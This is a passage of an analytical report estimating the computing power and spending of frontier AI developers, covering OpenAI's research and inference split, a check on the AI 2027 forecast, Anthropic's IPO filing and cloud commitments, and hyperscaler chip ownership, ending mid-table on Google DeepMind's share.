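The research fraction for 2024 comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. According to Epoch AI, press reports on these documents gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research computing, the last being an accounting charge that spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024. On that assumption, research and training made up $5 billion of the $6.8 billion total,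 or 74%.

The two-year assumption makes little difference. The fraction was 69% if OpenAI did not spread the cost at all, and 77% if it spread the cost over three years. A bigger concern is that the documents contained projections for the last quarter of the year.

Epoch AI estimates that the research fraction fell to roughly half, or about $8 billion, in 2025. Its other work suggests slightly more. It mentions a projection of about $9 billion for research computing, which would be 55% of the $16.3 billion total, and elsewhere assigns 40% of OpenAI's computing power to inference, leaving 60%.

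OpenAI's leaked accounts also suggest a figure above one half. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* took its numbers from audited documents that the Financial Times verified. TechSpot reports from the accounts that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, and that the cost of revenue, which includes running models for customers, was $7.5 billion. If the Microsoft payments all bought computing power and the cost of revenue was all inference, research took:

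10.59 ÷ (10.59 + 7.5) ≈ 59%

This estimate could be too high or too low. The sum omits research computing from other cloud companies, but OpenAI may record part of the cost of serving free users somewhere other than cost of revenue. The evidence for 2025 is consistent with a research fraction of 50–60%.

The fall in the research fraction is more certain than its level. Cost of revenue rose 2.8-fold, from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion, while total cloud spending rose 2.4-fold. The accounts also suggest that serving customers cost more in 2024 than the $1.8 billion in the investor documents. Using the full $2.65 billion cost of revenue instead lowers the 2024 research fraction from 74% to 65%, which is still above the range for 2025.

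OpenAI's research compute therefore grew from roughly 250,000–280,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 870,000–1,050,000 H100e a year later. This is a three- to fourfold increase, while its total computing power grew 4.5-fold.

### Experiments and final training runs

OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute budget on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for released models cost about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion total.

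GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive of the released models. Epoch AI estimates that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Even with all three at their highest values, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's research computing budget. It is therefore much more certain that most of the money went elsewhere than that the exact figure of 10% is right.

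Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released:

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
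|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research computing | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final training runs, share of research computing | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

For most models, Denain and Wu divide the number of operations in the training run by the number a chip actually performs per hour, which is 15–35% of its peak for most kinds of training. They then multiply the resulting chip-hours by an hourly price of $1.50 to $3. MiniMax's result depends heavily on the uncertain cost of training its video model Hailuo 02, which may have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

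A company behind the leaders can copy methods that already work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right.

These are shares of spending. Chips do fewer operations per hour during experiments because researchers have to restart failed jobs and fix errors, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

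The two Chinese companies spend a smaller share of their computing budgets on serving customers than OpenAI does. Based on figures Epoch AI compiled, research took 79% of MiniMax's computing budget in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year. Anthropic's research share was about 60%, much closer to OpenAI's. A high research share can mean that a developer has few customers.

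The share of OpenAI's research computing used for final training runs probably fell further in 2025. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research computing nearly doubled. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to take more than GPT-4.5.

### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

Dean's forecast was accurate on how much computing power the leading developer would have in 2025, but less so on how that developer would divide it:

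| | Dean's forecast | Estimates for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, end of 2024 (H100e) | 460,000 | 386,000 or 506,000 |
| Average computing power in 2025 (H100e) | 1 million | 0.9–1.1 million |
| Computing power around the end of 2025 (H100e) | 1.6 million | 1.74 million |
| Share of all chips around the end of 2025 | 9% | 8.7% |
| Spending on computing in 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16.3 billion |
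| Research fraction in 2024 | 65% | 65–74% |
| Research fraction in 2025 | 68% | 50–60% |
| Average research compute in 2025 (H100e) | 680,000 | 450,000–640,000 |

The right-hand column shows OpenAI's share of all 20 million H100e sold, not just those in use, because Dean does not subtract chips waiting for installation. The 2024 figures were Dean's estimates of the recent past, while the 2025 figures were forecasts. The forecasts for total computing power and share were within 10% of Epoch AI's central estimates.

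Dean expected the research fraction to rise slightly in 2025, but it fell as customers took a growing share. Because he had the direction wrong, the error is more serious than its size suggests. One year is not much evidence about 2027, when AI does most of the research in Dean's scenario, but a forecast for the next year or two should start from 50–60% rather than 68%.

OpenAI also seems to be earning less than the leading developer in Dean's forecast. Fortune (2026) reports that its revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, slightly below Dean's $14 billion. For 2026, Dean forecast $45 billion of revenue and up to $40 billion of spending on computing. OpenAI now expects about $36 billion of revenue and $50 billion of spending on computing. It is keeping up with the share he forecast by raising more money from investors and partners than he assumed.

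The split within research is harder to test, because Dean and Epoch AI use the word "experiments" for different things. Dean gives experiments 4% of the leading developer's computing power in 2024, while in Epoch AI's estimate most research compute went to experiments and other exploratory work. Side by side, their figures for 2024 are:

| | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% (all training runs) | 7% (final runs of released models) |
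| Synthetic data | 20% | Part of the 66% below |
| Experiments | 4% | Part of the 66% below |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | Part of the 66% below |
| All research other than training, as each defines it | 25% | 66% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 26% |
| Monitoring | 2% | Not separate |

Most of the disagreement would disappear if about 33 of Dean's 40 percentage points for training covered large-scale trial runs or models that OpenAI did not release. Some of them probably did, but Dean describes his training category as mainly one large pre-training run followed by reinforcement learning, so he probably also overestimated training.

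Confusing the two definitions could badly distort a takeoff forecast. A modeler who took Epoch AI's 66% to be experiment compute in Dean's sense would start with 16 times as much experiment compute as Dean does, and would conclude that OpenAI has little room to shift chips from training to experiments. In Dean's forecast, that shift provides much of the growth in experiment compute during 2027.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Dean expected that running AI researchers would take 4% of computing power in 2026. If monthly doubling continued, this share would grow eightfold in three months, so either the growth will slow soon or the share will rise well above 4%.

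### Plans for 2026 and 2027

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The plan seems to be on track, since Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year.

Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If most of the new chips are Blackwells, that would be roughly 5 to 7 million H100e, three to four times its total a year earlier. The world's working stock should be about 41 million H100e by then, assuming a one-quarter lag, so OpenAI's share would be 13–16%, up from 11%. Dean puts the leading developer's share at 14% of all chips from April 2026 to March 2027. Measured the same way, OpenAI's share would be slightly lower, at 10–13% of the 52 million H100e sold by the end of 2026.

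OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts at the end of that year as an example, which would mean that power grows 2.5 times a year from the end of 2025. Converting this to H100e requires a guess about the next generation of chips. If the chips added in 2027 provide 1,200 to 1,700 H100e per megawatt, which is 1 to 1.4 times as much as a GB200, OpenAI would have 14 to 17 million H100e, or 12–14% of the 120 million that chipmakers will probably have sold by then. Dean's forecast for the same date was about 18 million.

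Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported on 6 November that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027. Candidates who favor restrictions on data centers had just won in the US elections, which put permits for new sites in doubt.

OpenAI's long-term spending plan has grown during 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company told investors in February to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, and that a July presentation gave $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Part of the increase may be a change of definition, because the July figure includes infrastructure.

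Even the larger sum implies much slower growth than today's. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow by a factor of only about 1.64 a year to total $856 billion by 2030. If performance per dollar improved by 30–50% a year, OpenAI's computing power would slightly more than double each year. That is roughly as fast as the world stock is growing, so OpenAI's share would hardly rise after 2026. Spending could grow faster in 2027 and slower later.

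### Which contracts are firm

OpenAI's announcements about future supply add up to far more than 12 gigawatts, but some are more binding than others, and they overlap. For example, Nvidia's chips have to be installed in a data center that OpenAI may have announced separately, so adding chip deals to site deals can count the same capacity twice.

The chip deals with Nvidia and AMD are the largest. OpenAI and Nvidia announced a deployment of 10 gigawatts, with the first phase planned for the second half of 2026. Nvidia intends, but is not obliged, to invest up to $100 billion as the systems go into service. The AMD agreement of October 2025 covers roughly 6 gigawatts over several years, according to Fortune (2025).

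More recent contracts are smaller or cover only part of what OpenAI needs. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply 457 megawatts of capacity for six years, using AMD's MI455X chip. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Such a lease secures a site and power, but OpenAI still has to get the chips separately.

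At 1,200 to 1,700 H100e per megawatt, and with expected world sales of about 70 million H100e in 2027, these deals compare as follows:

| Deal | Size | How firm | Computing power (million H100e) | Relative to world sales in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, 2025 | $22 billion | Signed contracts | About 0.3 | Under 1% |
| TensorWave, 2026 | 457 MW | Contract with a fixed size and term | 0.5–0.8 | About 1% |
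| AMD, 2025 | 6 GW | Agreement over several years | 7–10 | 10–15% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 10 GW | Investment only intended, in stages | 12–17 | 17–24% |
| SB Energy, 2026 | 10 GW | Lease of a site | 12–17, if filled | Overlaps with the chip deals |

(The CoreWeave figure assumes five-year contracts at $1.50 per H100e-hour.)

The last column compares each whole deal with a single year's output. Spread over four years of rising output, the Nvidia and AMD deals would take a much smaller share of each year's chips. But the AMD deal is very large for AMD, which sold about 0.2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, 6 gigawatts would take it around ten years to supply. AMD can deliver only if it gets far more wafers, packaging and memory than it has so far.

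In October 2025 OpenAI also announced letters of intent under which Samsung and SK Hynix would supply memory for Stargate, its data center program, with a target of up to 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month. Letters of intent do not commit the memory makers to deliver that amount. Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) lists chip designers, cloud companies and energy suppliers among OpenAI's computing partners, but no memory maker. Unless the letters have led to firm orders, OpenAI still depends on the memory that its chip suppliers have reserved. Friar's post also gives test results for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house chip, which is for inference, but no production volume. The memory shortage will probably limit how many of these chips can be made.

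OpenAI's larger totals are even less precise. In April 2026 it announced that it had secured more than the 10 gigawatts it had promised for the United States by 2029, including over 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. Around the same time, it told investors that it had identified over 8 gigawatts and was planning for 30 by 2030, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. "Secured" and "identified" evidently measure different things, and neither means that chips are running. OpenAI had only 1.9 gigawatts in use at the start of the year.

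OpenAI can announce so much because it commits money in stages as demand appears and writes flexibility into its contracts, according to Friar's January post. This protects OpenAI if demand is lower than expected, but it also makes announced gigawatts an unreliable forecast of future capacity. The yearly spending figure is a better guide, because $50 billion in 2026 pays mostly for chips that OpenAI can use that year.

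## Anthropic: what its stock market filing shows

Outsiders know OpenAI's computing power from a few published totals and leaked accounts. Anthropic has disclosed more about its spending because US regulators require a prospectus before a company sells shares to the public. It filed this prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendment of 2 November, which added third-quarter results. Auditors have checked the accounts for 2023 to 2025 but not those for 2026. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so even the unaudited figures are better evidence than a leaked presentation.

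### Spending from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that this spending is growing about 4 times a year, compared with 3 times for OpenAI. Other figures from the filing fill in most of the path:

| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Yearly rate |
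|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | $0.43 billion |
| 2025 | About $7 billion | About $7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion | $14 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $22 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $39 billion |

The figure for 2025 is approximate. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), compute cost Anthropic 160% of its revenue in 2025, and Anthropic had projected revenue of about $4.5 billion.

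Anthropic's computing power grew more slowly than its spending in the third quarter. According to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came "under short-term commitments" and cost significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. If it cost twice as much, the quarter's bill would have been $7.4 billion at long-term prices. On that assumption, and if the second quarter included no short-term compute, computing power grew by about a third while spending grew by 77%. The second quarter probably did include some, so computing power likely grew by somewhere between those two figures.

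If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around the end of 2027. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, which suggests a yearly rate of about $57 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic would close the gap about 15 months after that quarter. Its trend is the less certain of the two, because its recent growth relied on expensive short-term rentals.

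### From dollars to chips

Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 1.19 million H100e. That was about 7% of the working stock and two thirds of what OpenAI had. Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in 2025, but is less sure of Anthropic's exact total than of OpenAI's.

The filing allows a rough check. At the $1.70 per H100e-hour that fits OpenAI's spending, Anthropic's bill for the first quarter of 2026 would pay for only 0.9 million H100e:

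$3.4 billion ÷ (2,190 hours × $1.70) ≈ 0.9 million

To get 1.19 million H100e for the same money, Anthropic would have to pay about $1.30. That price is believable because Anthropic uses many of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which cloud companies can offer more cheaply than Nvidia's. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) gives a higher figure of about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026. At the same computing power per megawatt, that would be 1.7 million H100e, as much as OpenAI had. This is hard to accept because, given Anthropic's bill, it would imply a price of about $0.90. The plausible range is therefore about 0.9 to 1.7 million H100e, with the upper end unlikely.

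The same method gives a wide range for the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic paid $1.70 for long-term compute and twice that for short-term compute, it had about 2 million H100e. If it paid $1.30 for all its compute, it had 3.5 million. The world's working stock averaged around 28 million during the quarter, assuming a one-quarter lag, so Anthropic's share was 7–12%. Its compute has probably grown as fast as the world stock, and may have grown faster.

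Expectations for later years are much higher. 22V Research reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, told investors to expect 5 gigawatts of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. In April 2026 the companies had agreed on only about 3.5 gigawatts in total for 2027 to 2031, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. At the 1,200 to 1,700 H100e per megawatt used above for OpenAI's 2027 chips, 5 gigawatts would be 6 to 8.5 million H100e, or 9–12% of expected world sales in 2027. Anthropic would also be adding chips from Amazon, Microsoft and others.

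22V Research adds up the announced deals and gets over 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. This total may include the same double counting as OpenAI's deals, and the firm warns that its timing could be imprecise.

### What the compute was for

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The research share may therefore have been about two thirds.

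It is hard to be more exact, because a company's accounts sort costs by purpose, and compute serves several purposes. The compute total cuts across the ordinary categories:

| Category | First half of 2026 | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | Computing for every purpose, mostly rented |
| Research and development | $9.7 billion | Research computing, researchers' pay and other research costs |
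| Cost of revenue | Under $3 billion of compute | Running models for customers, plus other costs of the service |
| Sales and marketing | | Includes the cloud companies' cut when they sell access to Claude |
| Purchases of property and equipment | $0.5 billion | The small part that Anthropic buys outright |

(The research total comes from R&D World, and the treatment of the cloud companies' cut from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.)

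The first two rows overlap by at least $1.7 billion, because they add up to $18.7 billion and Anthropic's operating costs for the half year were only $17.0 billion. The overlap is much larger if most compute went to research. The $9.7 billion can't all be research computing, because it is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill.

Free use could blur the split between research and serving customers, because a company can treat it as marketing, which is neither research nor part of the cost of revenue. Sales through cloud companies could also distort the split. If a cloud company runs Claude on its own servers and recovers the cost from its cut of the sales, some of the computing that serves customers never enters Anthropic's compute bill, and the research fraction looks higher than it is. Short-term compute also costs more, so the split of dollars may differ from the split of chips.

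Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* used press reports that put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, a research fraction of 60%. So Anthropic's research fraction seems to have held steady or risen in 2026, even though its revenue in the first half was more than three times that of all of 2025. OpenAI's fraction fell in 2025 as its sales grew. Anthropic could avoid a similar fall because it earned far more per dollar of compute than before. Its compute spending fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. Dean's forecast of a 70% research fraction for 2026 fits Anthropic better than OpenAI.

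Anthropic has also published a little about how it divides its research compute. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly report how they allocate their compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and that research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

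If research took 60–67% of all compute, AI-driven research used 7–8% of the total. Dean expected running AI researchers to take 4% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic's category may include experiments that AI agents start as well as the agents themselves, and one week in July may not be typical. The share may well have risen since. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in the amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

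### Minimum payments to three cloud companies

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts set a minimum that it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, as Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains:

| Cloud company | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
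| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. The averages understate how much compute these companies will supply later, because payments rise as new capacity opens.

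### Leases, and who guarantees them

Anthropic also has a newer arrangement, Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and puts them in data centers that partners build and run for it. The first of these data centers opened in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent under one set of five-year leases at $125.2 billion, before interest.

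The filing describes the strategy as securing data center capacity early and putting off the larger spending on chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centers for Anthropic with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt, and that filling slightly more than 1 gigawatt with TPUs took $34.5 billion of debt. Anthropic can therefore secure capacity for about a third of the cost of the chips per gigawatt, and choose the chips later.

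Anthropic did not borrow the $34.5 billion itself. The deal works like this:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPUs for five years.
2. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, on the strength of that lease, and buys the TPUs.
3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due to be paid out by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
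5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers most lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt because it profits from selling more TPUs. Of that $30 billion, $24 billion pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion of debt without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year on the $24 billion, but Broadcom's guarantee is worth less than that because part of the difference comes from the guaranteed lenders also being repaid first. Some investors lent without a guarantee, which suggests they were willing to rely on Anthropic alone to repay them in return for higher interest.

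The data center deals have a similar structure. Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centers, rents the buildings from their owners and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease.

These guarantees make it easier for Anthropic to get chips, but they protect the lenders. In a default, the same clauses would let Broadcom or Google take control of the equipment or buildings that Anthropic had been using.

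### Renting from SpaceX

The SpaceX contracts supplied Anthropic with computing power while it waited for this capacity. The first, from May 2026, cost $1.25 billion a month and ran to May 2029. InterCapital says it covered capacity in both of SpaceX's large clusters, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. By October, further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the two agreements now in force will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the contracted capacity.

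Anthropic does not name the provider of its $5.0 billion of short-term compute. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The two amounts are nearly equal, so SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of that compute.

This speed was expensive. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, so if the first contract had covered only that site, the price would have been:

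$1.25 billion ÷ (730 hours × 280,000) ≈ $6.10 per H100e-hour

The capacity in Colossus 2 lowers the real price, but it could still be well above the $1.70 that is consistent with OpenAI's spending. Anthropic says it will replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own facilities open. It has a strong reason to do so, because at full delivery it would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as its entire third-quarter compute bill.

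### Why the totals run from $517 billion to $900 billion

Press reports in autumn 2026 gave very different totals for what Anthropic had promised to spend. The lowest came from The Information before the October filing and is reported in Parekh's *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (2026). After the filing, Forlini gave $542–567 billion, while Downing and Mowshowitz gave about $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The October filing left the total blank. The November amendment filled it in, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a further update on 10 November.

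| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | $517 billion | Deals known to the press before the filing |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for TPUs in 2028–2031 |
| 28–29 October | About $800 billion | Probably purchase commitments, leases not yet started and deals signed after June |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
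| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

Much of the difference is due to timing. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started. By the end of June 2026, the commitments had grown to $265.6 billion and the leases to $321.4 billion, and deals after June added about $245 billion. These three amounts total about $832 billion, although Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which cannot be right, because commitments and leases then totaled only $105 billion.

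Forlini's total also includes estimated payments for Google's TPUs in 2028–2031, which the official total leaves out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts all such estimated payments left out of the official total at $150–175 billion. Adding them would bring that total to over $1 trillion.

The dates of Anthropic's payments matter more than the total for forecasting computing power. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that about $448 billion of the $895 billion is due before the end of 2030. Most of the rest is spread out to 2045, partly because some power and data center contracts last 20 years. A forecaster who spread the full $895 billion over the next four years would expect twice as much compute as Anthropic has ordered for that period.

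Anthropic's existing commitments require it to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, which is 1.8 times its annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026. The midpoints of the two periods are seven and a half months apart, so these commitments imply that spending will grow by a factor of about 2.5 per year.

Anthropic will probably spend more than $69.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors counts $45.8 billion of that total as firm long-term deals and $4.3 billion as conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is about what SpaceX would receive if Anthropic left at the earliest date the contracts allow. If Anthropic stays all year, it would pay SpaceX around $37 billion and spend about $87 billion in total, implying growth of about 3.5 times a year. To continue at 4 times a year, Anthropic would need to order still more compute.

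### How Anthropic could lose compute it counts on

Some of Anthropic's contracts give it much less control over next year's compute than others, and the SpaceX rental is the least secure. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose access to the chips between early April and the end of May.

Short-term compute made up half of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026. If it cost twice as much per unit of computing power as other compute, it supplied about a third of Anthropic's computing power. Losing it all at once would be a serious setback, but perhaps a brief one, because the firm long-term deals for the year to September 2027 are worth more than Anthropic's annualized spending in that quarter and buy more computing power per dollar. Without SpaceX, Anthropic would probably stop growing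 for some months and then have more compute than it has now.

SpaceX has a financial reason to keep the contract, since the unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. But SpaceX also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. If AI began to speed up research greatly, the chips might become worth more to SpaceX than the rent, and 90 days is short compared with the year or so that many takeoff forecasts cover. A takeoff model that gives a developer a fixed fleet of chips should leave out any that a competitor can take back within the forecast period.

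Other capacity may never arrive. About $213.8 billion of the commitments, or 24%, either depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising money, finding a site or getting permits, or allow a party to withdraw. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease for its facility. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only to make its best efforts to find financing. Anthropic expects to pay 2% of the $213.8 billion before October 2027, so these risks hardly affect forecasts for 2027 but matter much more for later years.

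In late October, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He has an interest in saying so because SpaceX competes with those companies for customers like Anthropic. Epoch AI's evidence from August suggests otherwise, but Broadcom and Google guaranteed the loans it describes. Smaller suppliers without such a guarantor could find it much harder to borrow.

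Google, Amazon and Microsoft pose a less obvious risk because all three have invested in Anthropic but also sell competing AI products. Forlini quotes the filing's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". The contracts commit Anthropic to minimum payments more clearly than they commit the suppliers to deliver on time, and a right to cancel undelivered capacity would not replace the computing power Anthropic needs. Google has the most influence because it rents TPUs to Anthropic, designs the ones that Anthropic leases through the Broadcom deal, and guarantees rent on the data centers that will house them.

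Anthropic has tried to limit this dependence by making its models run on Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its software can move work between suppliers' chips. This helps if one supplier is late or raises its prices, but in a general shortage there may be no spare chips to move to.

Finally, Anthropic could lose compute by failing to pay for it. Its customers mostly pay for what they use and can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), while its own payments are largely fixed. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what falls due in the following year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast of demand, near the 10th percentile.

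With that much cash, Anthropic would keep its chips for at least a year even if its sales fell moderately. It would have to pay for them anyway and could use the idle ones for research, so its research compute might rise for a while as its revenue fell.

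## Google, Meta and SpaceX: developers inside larger companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so outsiders can estimate their computing power from bills and contracts. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) belong to companies that own chips and also need them for other businesses. These parent companies disclose little about how they divide their chips, and they can change the division much faster than anyone can build new data centers.

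### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* takes the estimates of chips sold and divides them among the buyers. Custom chips are easy, because until the end of 2025 Google owned all the TPUs and Amazon all the Trainium chips. Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys, so Epoch AI works out the hyperscalers' purchases in three steps:

1. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue.
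2. Analysts' estimates for 2024 divide most of that revenue among Microsoft (21%), Meta (11%), Amazon (8%) and Google (8%).
3. Epoch AI adjusts these shares for 2025 to fit Nvidia's newer statements and the companies' capital expenditure. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, for example, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's spending during a rapid AI expansion. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13%.

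Hyperscalers also get more chips for their money, because they pay an estimated 5–10% less than smaller buyers. If half the market gets a discount of 7.5%, a hyperscaler's dollar buys about 4% more chips than the average price implies:

(1 − 0.5 × 0.075) ÷ (1 − 0.075) ≈ 1.04

For CoreWeave and xAI, Epoch AI starts from the capacity of their data centers instead. The result for the end of 2025 is roughly this:

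| Owner | Computing power (million H100e) | Share of all chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% |
| Chinese companies | 1.0 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.9 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.6 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.3 | 17% |

Google leads because of its TPUs, which make up about three quarters of its computing power. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates were equivalent to 0.3 to 1.6 million H100s for 2024 and 2025. Smuggling could therefore have more than doubled the computing power that Chinese companies own.

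Epoch AI's published ownership shares stop at the end of 2025, but Google's share at the end of September 2026 can be roughly estimated. TPU shipments in the first nine months of 2026 came to about 4 million H100e, if the first quarter resembled the second. Perhaps 1 million of these went to Anthropic, for which Broadcom planned to deliver about 1 gigawatt of TPUs, or 1.4 million H100e, during the year. If Google again bought 9% of Nvidia's chips, as it did in 2025, it gained another 1.2 million H100e. Together with the chips it already had, Google would then own about 9 million of the 41 million H100e sold by the end of September, or 22%.

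The hyperscalers' combined share of 71% may also have stopped rising. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the five hyperscalers.

### From Google's fleet to DeepMind's share

Epoch AI gets from Google's chips to DeepMind's by estimating how many are running and then how Google divides them:

| Step | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned at the end of 2025 (million H100e) | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 |
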